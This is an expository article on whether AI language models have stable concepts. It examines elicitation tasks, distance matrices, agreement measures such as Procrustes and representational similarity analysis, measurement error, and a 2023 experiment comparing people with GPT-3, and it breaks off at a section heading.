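# Whether AI systems have stable concepts: agreement between different ways of eliciting them

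## Concepts, elicitation tasks and the argument from inconsistency

A concept, as most cognitive scientists use the word, is a mental representation of a thing or a kind of thing, such as hammers or birds. Psychologists cannot observe concepts directly, so they infer how a person's concepts are arranged from the features the person lists for a thing, the similarities they see, and the words that come to mind. Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have given them the same tasks since the models became able to follow written instructions. The models' answers to different tasks are not always consistent with each other. Some researchers infer from this that the models have no stable concepts, and some go on to infer that the models do not understand the words they produce.

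*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, using a set of thirty tools and reptiles. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for features, its answers for both the hammer and the saw included having a handle and being a tool. Its answers for the gecko included having a tail, being able to stick to surfaces and being nocturnal. Counting shared features places the hammer and saw close together and the gecko far from both.

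Suppose the model does three more tasks, with results invented for illustration. Asked which of hammer, saw and gecko is the odd one out, it answers "gecko", which fits. Then it rates each pair for similarity from 1 to 7, giving hammer and saw a 4, saw and gecko a 4, and hammer and gecko a 1. It may have given saw and gecko a 4 because both have teeth, or because 4 is a safe middle rating, but either way the ratings place the saw midway between the other two. Last, the model gives the first word that goes with each item, answering "nail" for hammer, "wood" for saw and "lizard" for gecko. No answers overlap, so by this measure all three things are equally unrelated. The four tasks have now produced three different arrangements, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, is the model's concept of a saw.

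### Concepts and conceptions

Part of the difficulty is that psychologists use "concept" for two things, which Shea (2024) separates in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In Shea's usage, a concept is a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. (Many theorists want this recombination to be unrestricted, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Philosophers call this the generality constraint.) A conception is the information the thinker draws on when using the concept, such as typical features, remembered examples, causal theories and knowledge of what the thing is for.

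Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep them as pets can share the concept of a bird but have quite different conceptions of birds. A conception can also be wrong without the concept changing. A patient who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles has a mistaken conception of arthritis, but the belief is still about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct it.

The double use grew out of research on categorisation. Psychologists wanted to know what information people use when they decide that something is a bachelor or a bird, and at first they proposed definitions, such as "unmarried eligible male human". If that had been right, the distinction between a representation and its information would hardly have mattered, since every thought about bachelors would have started from the definition. But very few concepts turned out to have satisfactory definitions, and the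 experiments counted against definitions having any such role. Eleanor Rosch proposed that people instead use prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a kind typically have. On this view a penguin is an atypical bird, and people take longer to classify it. Other psychologists proposed that people use stored examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and still others that they use theories. For example, children reliably hold that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even after it has come to look and behave like a cat.

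According to Shea, the field gradually accepted that people use all of these candidates, and use different ones on different occasions even for the same subject. By then, each candidate was already called a "concept". Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) describe representations at several levels of complexity, from "sparse, atomic concepts" to knowledge-intensive ones.

The philosopher Edouard Machery took this variety to show that there are no concepts. Shea prefers to keep the word "concept" for the representation and let the information vary. Rey (2010) had replied to Machery along similar lines in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, arguing that people's conceptions vary widely but the underlying concepts are stable. The distinction matters for language models because the tasks psychologists use to study "concepts" elicit answers based on conceptions, so researchers can only infer what the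 concepts themselves are like.

### The tasks

An elicitation task is a procedure for getting responses from a person or a model that a researcher can use to infer conceptual structure. The researcher usually wants to find a similarity structure, which is the full pattern of how similar the items in a set are to one another. Five tasks are common in work on language models, and they elicit this structure in quite different ways.

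Feature listing starts with a request such as "List all the properties of a hammer." In the verification step, the researcher pools the features and checks each one against every item, with questions like "In one word, Yes/No: Do geckos have handles?" Two items then count as similar to the extent that they share features. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, point out that people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and little else, yet most agree, when asked, that it is true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. In their data, the features people listed came to about 20 per item, and the total rose to about 700 per item after two language models checked the remaining combinations of item and feature.

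In a triplet judgement, the respondent is asked, for example, "Which is more similar in meaning to hammer?" and told to answer only "saw" or "gecko". In another version, the respondent picks the odd one out of three things, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022). A single choice carries little information, and some triplets have no good answer (in one trial of the 2023 experiment, the choice was whether a caiman or a tortoise is more like an anvil). Researchers therefore collect thousands of choices and look for the spatial arrangement of the items that best predicts them. The task is widely used, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, 2025) applied it to more than 75 models.

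Pairwise rating is the only one of the five tasks in which the answer is a number. The prompt gives a scale, usually from 1 ("extremely dissimilar") to 7 ("extremely similar"), followed by a question such as how similar a hammer and a saw are. Thirty items make 435 pairs, and the ratings can go more or less directly into a similarity table.

Free association tasks do not ask about similarity. In *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the first three words they associate with a cue, and gave the example "sea", followed by "water, beach, sun". They repeated the prompt 100 times for each of about 12,000 cues, to match an existing collection of human answers. A researcher can infer from such data that two cues are close in meaning if they produce the same responses about equally often.

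Forced choice from a list also starts from a cue, but limits the answers. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) showed models a word with 16 candidates and had them select the two most closely related to it. In their prompt's example, the cue is "dog", the candidates include "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash", and the answer is "cat, leash". Each of their 5,000 nouns was the cue for 313 such lists, enough for every other noun to appear beside it once. A model doing this task sometimes has to choose between words that have little to do with the cue, such as "violin" and "kiwi" for "hammer". Free association seldom produces such pairings.

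### From prompt to hidden states to text

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, a study that matches brain recordings to a language model, gives the example of "corkscrew", which the Llama 3.1 tokenizer cuts into "c", "orks" and "crew". The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which is the same every time that token occurs.

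The network revises these lists in a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, weighted by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The version of Llama 3.1 that Schiekiera and colleagues tested has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

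After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position of the prompt to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a toy prompt made up of "refund", "order" and "please". The final hidden state is at "please" but combines information from all three, so the model can use it to predict what follows the whole prompt. The scores become probabilities, and the program selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It may always select the most probable token, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different answers. Without further training, a model would only continue text in plausible ways, so developers train it on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies to make it answer questions.

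Older systems such as word2vec gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so a researcher had to measure the distance between "hammer" and "saw" only once. In current models, only the input embedding is fixed. From the first layer upwards, the hidden state for a word also depends on the text around it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) notes that in models that generate text from left to right, this means the preceding text. For example, the triplet prompt can be written with the options first: answer "saw" or "gecko", which is more similar in meaning to "hammer"? The hidden state at "saw" then reflects only the opening instruction, while the one at "gecko" also reflects "saw", and the one at "hammer" reflects both options. Swapping the options changes all three hidden states.

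A language model has no single hidden state for "gecko", so a researcher who wants one has to choose a context. Schiekiera and colleagues tried four. They averaged the word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, and they also took its hidden state from the question "What is the meaning of the word…?" and from the instructions for each of their two tasks. Suresh and colleagues (2023) see this dependence on context as a reason to doubt that a word has any meaning for such a model apart from the text it appears in.

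### Four senses of "stable"

In the simplest sense, a system is consistent if it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. It can fail this test for shallow reasons. *SALMAN* (2025) compares repeated runs on identical inputs. In one case, the similarity between the output representations fell to 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match, while a pooled measure of the internal state stayed at 0.99 or 1.00. Most of the variation came from random token selection, and always choosing the most probable token largely removes it.

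Stability under rewording is harder to achieve. Abramski and colleagues warn that a model's output can depend heavily on small variations in the prompt. Millière and Buckner describe how superficial rephrasing can make task performance collapse, which sceptics cite as evidence of shallow pattern matching. Translation is an extreme form of rewording, and *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot gave inconsistent answers to the same questions in different languages. The paper distinguishes this from disagreement between different models, which is not evidence that any one of them is unstable.

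Concepts can also be stable across tasks, meaning that feature lists, triplets and ratings all yield the same similarity structure. The structural coherence of a person or model is the degree to which these tasks agree. Structural coherence can occur without the other kinds of stability, and vice versa. A model that always rates saw and gecko at 4 and always picks the gecko as the odd one out is repeatable but may still be incoherent. Another model's individual answers might vary between runs while the overall pattern stays the same across tasks.

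Finally, "stable" can mean that the network represents a word the same way in every context. These models can't strictly do this above the input embedding, because the surrounding text helps determine each hidden state. A looser definition requires only that the relations between representations hold, so that "hammer" stays nearer to "saw" than to "gecko" in each context even as all three hidden states change. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests, as a direction to explore, that concepts are stable in this relational sense.

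### The argument

The route from inconsistent answers to missing understanding has six steps.

1. A stable concept is a single structure that guides behaviour across tasks.
2. If there is one structure, different tasks recover it, up to measurement error.
3. In language models, different tasks do not recover one structure.
4. So language models lack stable concepts.
5. Understanding requires stable concepts.
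6. So language models do not understand.

Here, "stable" means stable across tasks. Step 1 comes from theories of human memory. In the 2023 paper, Suresh and colleagues appeal to models on which a common conceptual "core", fairly well insulated from context, underlies a person's behaviour in many different tasks. Step 2 is the working assumption of anyone who uses these tasks to study the mind. Schiekiera and colleagues treat word association as a measuring device from which a researcher can reconstruct an approximate map of a system that nobody can observe. The map is only approximate because scales are coarse, samples are finite and some questions have no good answer. The phrase "up to measurement error" allows for disagreement from these sources, but not for disagreement that would remain if the measurements were perfect.

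Step 3 is an empirical claim. Its best-known support is the 2023 experiment, in which the structures from people agreed closely across tasks and those from GPT-3 agreed less. From this result, the paper moves towards step 4, suggesting that the model may not have a coherent core behind its behaviour.

Other papers address steps 5 and 6. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model produces an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judges whether it is one. The paper interprets mismatches as a form of conceptual misunderstanding that comes from using concepts inconsistently as well as from having them wrong. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, concludes from "profound conceptual inconsistency" that language models lack a key component of robust, human-like understanding.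 Step 6 is a stronger claim because it denies that they have understanding of any kind.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3, and step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5. Anyone who thinks that language models understand must therefore reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5. Which one they reject matters, because rejecting only step 5 leaves step 4 in place, and a model could then lack stable concepts and still understand.

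## Similarity structure and how agreement between two structures is measured

Step 2 of the argument is that different tasks recover the same conceptual structure, up to measurement error. To check this, a researcher has to turn yes/no answers, choices and ratings into the same kind of object, then score how well two such objects agree. Decisions at both stages can make a model look more or less coherent without any change in its answers.

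### From responses to distances

The common object is a distance matrix, a table with one row and one column per item, where each cell holds the distance between two items.

Feature lists need the most processing. Suppose a model's verified answers for three items and six features come out as follows (the answers are invented):

| | has a handle | is a tool | is metal | has teeth | has a tail | is nocturnal |
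|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gecko | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measure of similarity between two rows $a$ and $b$ is their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_f a_f b_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f a_f^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_f b_f^2}}$$

When every entry is 0 or 1, the cosine between two objects is the number of features they share divided by the square root of the product of their feature counts. The hammer has three features, the saw has four, and they share three, so their cosine is 3/√12, or 0.87. The cosine distance is 1 minus that, or 0.13. The saw and the gecko share only their teeth, so their distance is 0.71, and the hammer and the gecko share nothing, so theirs is 1.00.

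In the human data that Suresh and colleagues used, four raters checked each feature against each item, and the researchers counted a feature as present if at least one rater said yes. Requiring a majority could have given different distances.

Ratings convert to distances more directly. Subtracting each rating from 7 turns the invented ratings from the previous section (4 for hammer and saw, 4 for saw and gecko, 1 for hammer and gecko) into distances of 3, 3 and 6. A model may rate "hammer, saw" differently from "saw, hammer", but a distance matrix holds only one value per pair. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people rated each pair of words in one order and the language models rated it in both. People also use number scales differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives this as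 the reason researchers turned to triplets.

Triplet choices contain no distances at all, only comparisons. Researchers get distances from them by ordinal embedding, which means looking for positions in space that make the observed choices as probable as possible. The program starts with the items in arbitrary positions, calculates how probable each choice would be, and moves the points to raise those probabilities. In the "crowd kernel" version that Suresh and colleagues used, the probability that someone picks $b$ over $c$ as more similar to $a$ is

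$$P(b \text{ over } c \mid a)=\frac{\mu+d_{ac}^2}{2\mu+d_{ab}^2+d_{ac}^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points and $\mu$ is a small constant that stops the probability from reaching 0 or 1. If the saw is 1 unit from the hammer and the gecko is 3 units away, then (leaving out $\mu$) the respondent should pick the saw 9 times in 10.

Eighteen people made 200 choices each in that experiment, or 3,600 in total, and 30 items allow 12,180 different triplets. The researchers fitted the points to 90% of the choices and predicted the remaining 10% with 75% accuracy. Two people also agreed with each other about 75% of the time, so the predictions probably could not have been much more accurate.

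*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* turns odd-one-out choices into a table of similarities between objects. It defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that a third object is the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. Nobody could collect that many choices for every pair, so the paper computes the probabilities from a 66-dimensional embedding.

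### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling does for distance matrices what ordinal embedding does for triplets: it turns them into points on a map. The classical version computes

$$B=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,J D^{(2)} J$$

where $D^{(2)}$ is the table of squared distances and multiplying by $J$ on both sides subtracts the row and column means. If the distances are exact, each entry of $B$ is the product of two items' coordinates, summed over dimensions. The eigenvectors of $B$ then give the coordinates, after multiplying each one by the square root of its eigenvalue. The researcher keeps the two or three dimensions with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

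The rating distances above fit on a map exactly, with all three items on a line and the saw halfway between the other two. No map can reproduce the feature distances, because going from the hammer to the gecko through the saw (0.13 + 0.71 = 0.84) is shorter than going directly (1.00), which cannot happen in ordinary space. Classical scaling approximates them with a line that puts the saw 0.27 from the hammer and 0.73 from the gecko, which roughly doubles the distance between the two tools.

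People's judgements can have the same problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that representing similarity judgements as distances in a space has been controversial in cognitive science, because the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that these judgements violate the rules that distances must follow.

Suresh and colleagues put their 15 tools and 15 reptiles into three dimensions. An exact map of 30 items can need up to 29 dimensions, and the smaller map keeps those with the largest contrasts. If tools and reptiles are far apart, that split takes up most of one dimension, leaving only the other two for differences among the tools and among the reptiles.

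### Scoring the agreement

The most direct way to compare two distance matrices is to list the distances from each in the same order and correlate the lists. This is representational similarity analysis:

$$r=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{D_1(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{D_2(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

The method comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented it as a way to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models. It is hard to say which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording, but comparing distances between items doesn't require knowing this. For the three invented items, the feature distances (0.13, 0.71, 1.00) and the rating distances (3, 3, 6) correlate at 0.76, so they share 57% of their variance.

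Procrustes analysis compares maps. It shifts, resizes, rotates and if necessary mirrors one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of coordinates, centred and scaled so that the squares in each add up to 1, the Procrustes correlation is

$$r_P=\max_{R}\ \mathrm{trace}(R^{\top}X^{\top}Y)$$

where $R$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. The squared correlation, $r_P^2$, is the measure in the 2023 experiment, and $1-r_P^2$ is the squared mismatch left after the best fit.

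For the hammer, saw and gecko, the same answers share 93% of their variance by Procrustes analysis but 57% by the other measure. Scaling explains little of the gap, because correlating the distances on the two maps still gives only 61%. The rest arises because the measures count different things as agreement. The Procrustes figure is high largely because both maps have the hammer and gecko at opposite ends with the saw somewhere between them. The correlation of distances subtracts the average distance first, so it is lowered considerably by the saw being close to the hammer on one map and halfway on the other. Percentages from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

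Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less of the information. Schiekiera and colleagues take the $k$ words closest to each word in both structures and calculate what proportion the two sets have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(i)=\frac{|N_k^{1}(i)\cap N_k^{2}(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, the saw is the nearest neighbour of both the hammer and the gecko in both tasks. The saw's nearest neighbour is the hammer by features, but the hammer and gecko tie by ratings. The average overlap is either 1 or 2/3, depending on how the program breaks the tie, and a seven-point scale produces many ties.

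All of these scores leave something out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that neighbour overlap does not constrain distances, so two structures can have the same neighbours and still differ in how far apart they place tools and reptiles. The paper also cites evidence from comparisons of vision and language models that overlap falls sharply on larger sets of items unless $k$ grows with the set. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that a single score for a whole set hides which items cause the disagreement. For example, a Procrustes score of 0.8 could mean that one item is badly out of place or that all of them are slightly off.

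Representational similarity analysis has a different weakness, which is that its distances can mostly reflect one feature even when the network also outputs another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes this in small networks trained to output two features of unequal difficulty, where one feature can take up much more of the internal representation than the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks simple enough to solve mathematically, and reports that two networks that compute the same function reliably get a matching score only when constraints on the networks force a unique similarity structure. A low score between two sets of hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the networks do different things.

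A score also needs a baseline, since unrelated structures don't always score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance overlap between two sets of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ items. With $k=5$, that is 0.17 for 30 items but only 0.001 for 5,000. The Procrustes baseline rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Three dimensions for 30 items is fairly safe. But if the points were hidden states with 4,096 numbers each, two random sets of 30 would match almost perfectly, because random points in that many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Picking the best-matching pair of layers from two networks inflates the score further, especially if the networks are deep.

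Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the item labels in one structure many times, score each shuffled version, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. When the search covers many layers, the shuffled versions have to go through the same search.

### Noise makes one structure look like two

Suppose a model has a single fixed structure and two tasks each measure it with some random error. The errors are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance between the two sets of distances, but they do add to the variance of each. The correlation therefore shrinks. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, trace this result to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. In terms of reliability, which is the share of a measurement's variance that is not error, it is

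$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

If one task has a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the observed correlation between them is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even when the underlying structure is exactly the same in both. That is only 40% shared variance, so a reader who didn't know the reliabilities could easily conclude that the two structures were largely different.

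Averaging answers across raters raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one rater's answers have a reliability of 0.5, the mean of ten such raters' answers has a reliability of 0.91. Replacing 0.5 with 0.91 in the example raises the expected correlation to 0.85, or 73% shared variance. In the 2023 experiment, ten people each rated all 435 pairs. A model that rates every pair once is comparable to a single rater, so it could show 40% shared variance where people show 73%, even if its structure were exactly as stable as theirs. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrates the effect on real data. When part of the data from well-measured tasks was removed, the correlations between the tasks tended to drop below their original values.

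The formula can be reversed to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. This works on average but is unstable when the tasks are noisy. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Collecting more data is a better solution when possible, and it usually is possible with language models.

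The reliability used in the formula also has to be that of the quantity being compared. Suresh and colleagues report agreement between raters of 0.81 for feature listing and 0.98 for pairwise ratings. With these values, the formula allows at most 79% shared variance between the two tasks, yet the paper's coherence score for them is 84%. However, the 0.81 measures agreement about features, not the reliability of the distances computed from them, and a Procrustes score doesn't follow the formula exactly anyway. The paper gives no reliability for triplets because each person saw different ones. A study can avoid this problem by repeating its triplets. The 2,555 triplets in *Cat, Rat, Meow* have at least 17 judgements each.

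A more useful estimate of reliability comes from randomly splitting the responses to one task into two halves, building a structure from each half, and comparing the two structures with the same score used later to compare tasks. If a language model always selects the most probable token, repeated runs are identical and the reliability is a meaningless 1.00. The repetitions therefore have to differ in ways that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options.

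### Coarse categories make two structures look like one

Measured agreement can also be misleadingly high when two tasks share only a coarse split between groups. Suppose two tasks both separate 15 tools from 15 reptiles, with a mean distance of 2 within groups and 10 between them, and each task adds independent variation to the distances with a standard deviation of 1. The two sets of distances correlate strongly because of the split, even though the tasks don't agree on which tools are alike or which reptiles are alike.

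Of the 435 pairs, 210 are within groups and 225 are between. The variance that comes from the split alone is

$$\frac{210}{435}\times\frac{225}{435}\times(10-2)^2\approx 16$$

and each task's own variation adds 1. The expected correlation is 16/17, or 0.94, which is 89% shared variance. If the comparison covers only the tools, the expected correlation is zero.

The score also depends on how far apart the groups are. If the mean distance between groups is 4 instead of 10, the split contributes a variance of only 1 and the correlation falls to 0.50, or 25% shared variance, even though the tasks agree about exactly the same thing as before. So if people put tools and reptiles at opposite ends of a scale and a model puts them somewhat closer together, people will look more coherent than the model, whether or not their answers agree better across tasks on finer distinctions.

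The remedy is to compare structures within categories as well. *Behavioral correlates of cortical semantic representations modeled by word vectors* compared people's judgements of words with distances derived from brain activity. A simple split between animate and inanimate things might have produced the whole correlation, so the researchers repeated the analysis within each of six categories and found significant correlations in four.

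Correlations within a category will usually be lower than correlations across categories, even if the structure is stable, because the true distances vary less while the noise stays the same. If the true distances among tools and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability within tools is only 0.5. A low correlation among tools is evidence of disagreement only if it is lower than expected from the reliabilities within tools.

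### Agreement that comes from the method

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addresses a more general version of the problem. Psychologists used to support a new test by showing that it correlated with an existing one. Campbell and Fiske argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", so its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the way of measuring it. Two tests can therefore correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. To separate these two effects, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

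One of their examples comes from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" in two ways, through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. Pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The ratings were reliable (0.82 for courtesy), but they evidently measured something like a general good opinion of the child.

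Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
- That correlation should exceed the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

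They found that the data psychologists actually had often failed the second and third.

Tests of language models have the same difficulty. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A shared answer format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text graded by another model) predicted whether two benchmarks ranked the models alike better than a shared subject did. The standardised effect was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. One multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text tests of refusal.

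Campbell and Fiske wrote about traits that differ between people, so their scheme must be adapted to similarity structures. The methods are the elicitation tasks, and the closest equivalent of a trait is the structure of one source, meaning one model or one group of people. A model's triplets and ratings should then agree with each other better than its triplets agree with another model's ratings or triplets. The split between tools and reptiles fails this test because almost any source will reproduce it in any task.

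The second comparison may be too demanding for models, since two models trained on similar text could have nearly the same structure. In that case, a model's results on different tasks should still agree about as well as possible given the noise, but the agreement won't be specific to that model. A more direct worry is that the same response habit could affect both tasks. If a model tends to choose the more common word whenever it is unsure, common words will seem close to everything in both a triplet task and a forced choice from a list. Saccenti and colleagues show that such errors, which affect both measurements in the same way, can raise a correlation instead of lowering it.

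### What a fair test of coherence needs

*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared how 16 people arranged 96 pictures by similarity with activity patterns in a visual region of the brain, recorded from four other people. To compare reliability fairly, the researchers drew 5,000 random groups of four from the 16. A simple model of the categories explained 59% of the variance in the arrangements and 39% in the brain data, so the researchers added noise to the arrangements until the two figures matched before comparing which categories each emphasised. They also tested the correlation between arrangements and brain data separately within subsets of the pictures.

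A test of whether a model is less coherent than people needs similar precautions. It must measure reliability for every task and every source, using the distances and the same score that measures coherence. It must also match the amount of averaging by having each model answer each question about as many times as there were people, with varied prompts. Agreement within tools and within reptiles must be reported separately from agreement over all 435 pairs. The scores must also be compared with other sources, or at least with shuffled labels, to show how much agreement is easy to get.

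With those figures, "up to measurement error" in step 2 can be quantified. If two tasks both have a reliability of 0.9 within tools, a single structure should give a correlation of about 0.9 there, and a correlation of 0.5 would need some other explanation. The model might have no such structure, but the tasks might also lead it to use the same information differently. For example, a rating task might lead it to weigh what tools are for, and a feature task what they are made of. Both tasks could then give reliable answers that disagree. Averaging wouldn't remove that disagreement, because it isn't measurement error in Spearman's sense. Step 2 therefore also needs the assumption that the tasks draw on the same information in the same way.

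## Agreement across tasks: the experiment comparing people with GPT-3

Step 3 of the argument is that different tasks do not recover the same structure from a language model. Most of the evidence for this comes from one experiment, which Suresh and colleagues published in December 2023. It compared people with GPT-3 on feature listing, triplets and pairwise ratings. *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans* (Suresh, Padua and colleagues, 2023) had reported an earlier version without the ratings, and GPT-3's results were quite different in the two versions.

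### What the people and the models did

The thirty items were 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians, including a toad and a salamander. Suresh and colleagues chose these categories because they cover both living and nonliving things and contain smaller groups, such as snakes, lizards and crocodilians.

The human data came from separate studies. The features came from an existing Dutch-language collection, for which 1,003 people in Belgium each listed about ten features per word for six to ten words. They were asked for different sorts of features, including how a thing looks and smells, what it is for and where it comes from. Eighteen people recruited through an American crowdsourcing site made the triplet choices in English, and ten people rated the pairs.

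GPT-3 (the "DaVinci" variant) listed features for each item five times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model selects tokens, and at 0 it always selects the most probable one. The researchers split the answers into 580 distinct features and asked GPT-3, at temperature 0, whether each feature was true of each item. GPT-3 had listed 786 of the 17,400 possible pairs of an item and a feature, and it answered yes to 7,845. It also answered the same triplet questions as the people.

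The wording sometimes differed between people and models. In the rating task, people read only "On a scale of 1-7, how similar is a hammer to a saw?", or the equivalent for another pair. The models' prompt gave every number a label, including "likely dissimilar" for 3, "neutral" for 4 and "likely similar" for 5. Those labels mix up how similar two things are with how sure the respondent is, which probably made the models' ratings a worse measure of similarity.

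The 2023 paper also tested FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2, two models that Google had trained to follow instructions. Some of their answers were strange. Asked whether a chisel or a toad is more similar to a paint brush, FLAN-UL2 answered "toad". Both models judged an alligator more similar to a shovel than a spanner is. Asked whether a caiman or a crocodile is more similar to a shovel, FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous". GPT-3 chose the chisel and the spanner. Suresh and colleagues report that later work in the same laboratory found that FLAN-T5 also tended to answer "true" when checking features. Answers like "Dangerous" look more like trouble with the task than evidence about concepts, so the main evidence against stable concepts comes from GPT-3.

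### The scores

For people and GPT-3, the 2023 paper gives these squared Procrustes correlations:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| features and ratings | 84% | less than half |
| triplets and ratings | 72% | less than half |

GPT-3's agreement is lower than people's in every row, but the size of the gap varies a lot. Its features and triplets agree with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings do. Both large gaps involve its ratings, which also matched people poorly, capturing 32% of the variance in the human feature structure, 14% in the human triplet structure and 51% in the structure from human ratings. So GPT-3 did badly on one task, and its results on the other two agreed moderately well. The paper's title makes a much broader claim, that conceptual structure does not cohere in large language models.

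Suresh and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before answering, brought the models' structures closer to people's. However, it increased coherence for only some models, and none came near the human level. They did not try more elaborate methods, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, and they acknowledge that these might have produced more coherence.

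The variance shared by GPT-3's feature and triplet structures also rose by more than 20 points, from less than half in the earlier version of the paper to 72% in the later one, which is still 24 points below the figure for people. The cause of the rise is unclear. The later paper shows answers from two releases of the model, davinci-002 and davinci-003, so the release may have changed, and the prompts may have changed too. The human figure also rose, from 90% to 96%, although both versions describe 18 people making 3,600 choices. If details of the procedure can move the score about as far as the gap between people and GPT-3, that gap is weak evidence for a deep difference between two kinds of mind.

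This history probably also explains an inconsistency in the 2023 paper. In the conclusion, Suresh and colleagues write that the structure from GPT-3's triplets matches neither people nor GPT-3's own features well, but in the results section they report much better agreement with both. The conclusion's description fits the poorer results in the earlier version, where it also appears, and they seem to have kept the text when the results improved. Anyone who reads only the conclusion will think that all of GPT-3's tasks disagreed with one another.

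### The weak task

GPT-3's ratings could have failed because the model had no settled structure, or because it was bad at producing numbers on a scale. Evidence from the rating task alone favours the second explanation. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked many models to rate all pairs of 67 object words and compared the results with the average ratings of eight people. The ratings from GPT-3.5, the next generation after GPT-3, had a correlation of only 0.456 with the human ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.696, GPT-4o 0.740, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.765 and GPT-5-mini 0.776. The full-size GPT-5.2 fell back to 0.706, but the newer models are still far better than GPT-3.5 at the task that contributed most to GPT-3's apparent incoherence.

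GPT-3.5's ratings were also sensitive to irrelevant wording. Ogg and colleagues had each model play a series of participants with invented names, such as "Ms. Olson". Dropping the names raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.456 to 0.521 but hardly affected GPT-5-mini's. A poor result on this task from a model of that period is therefore weak evidence by itself, though this doesn't show that GPT-3 had a coherent structure hidden behind its ratings.

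### How much comes from telling tools from reptiles

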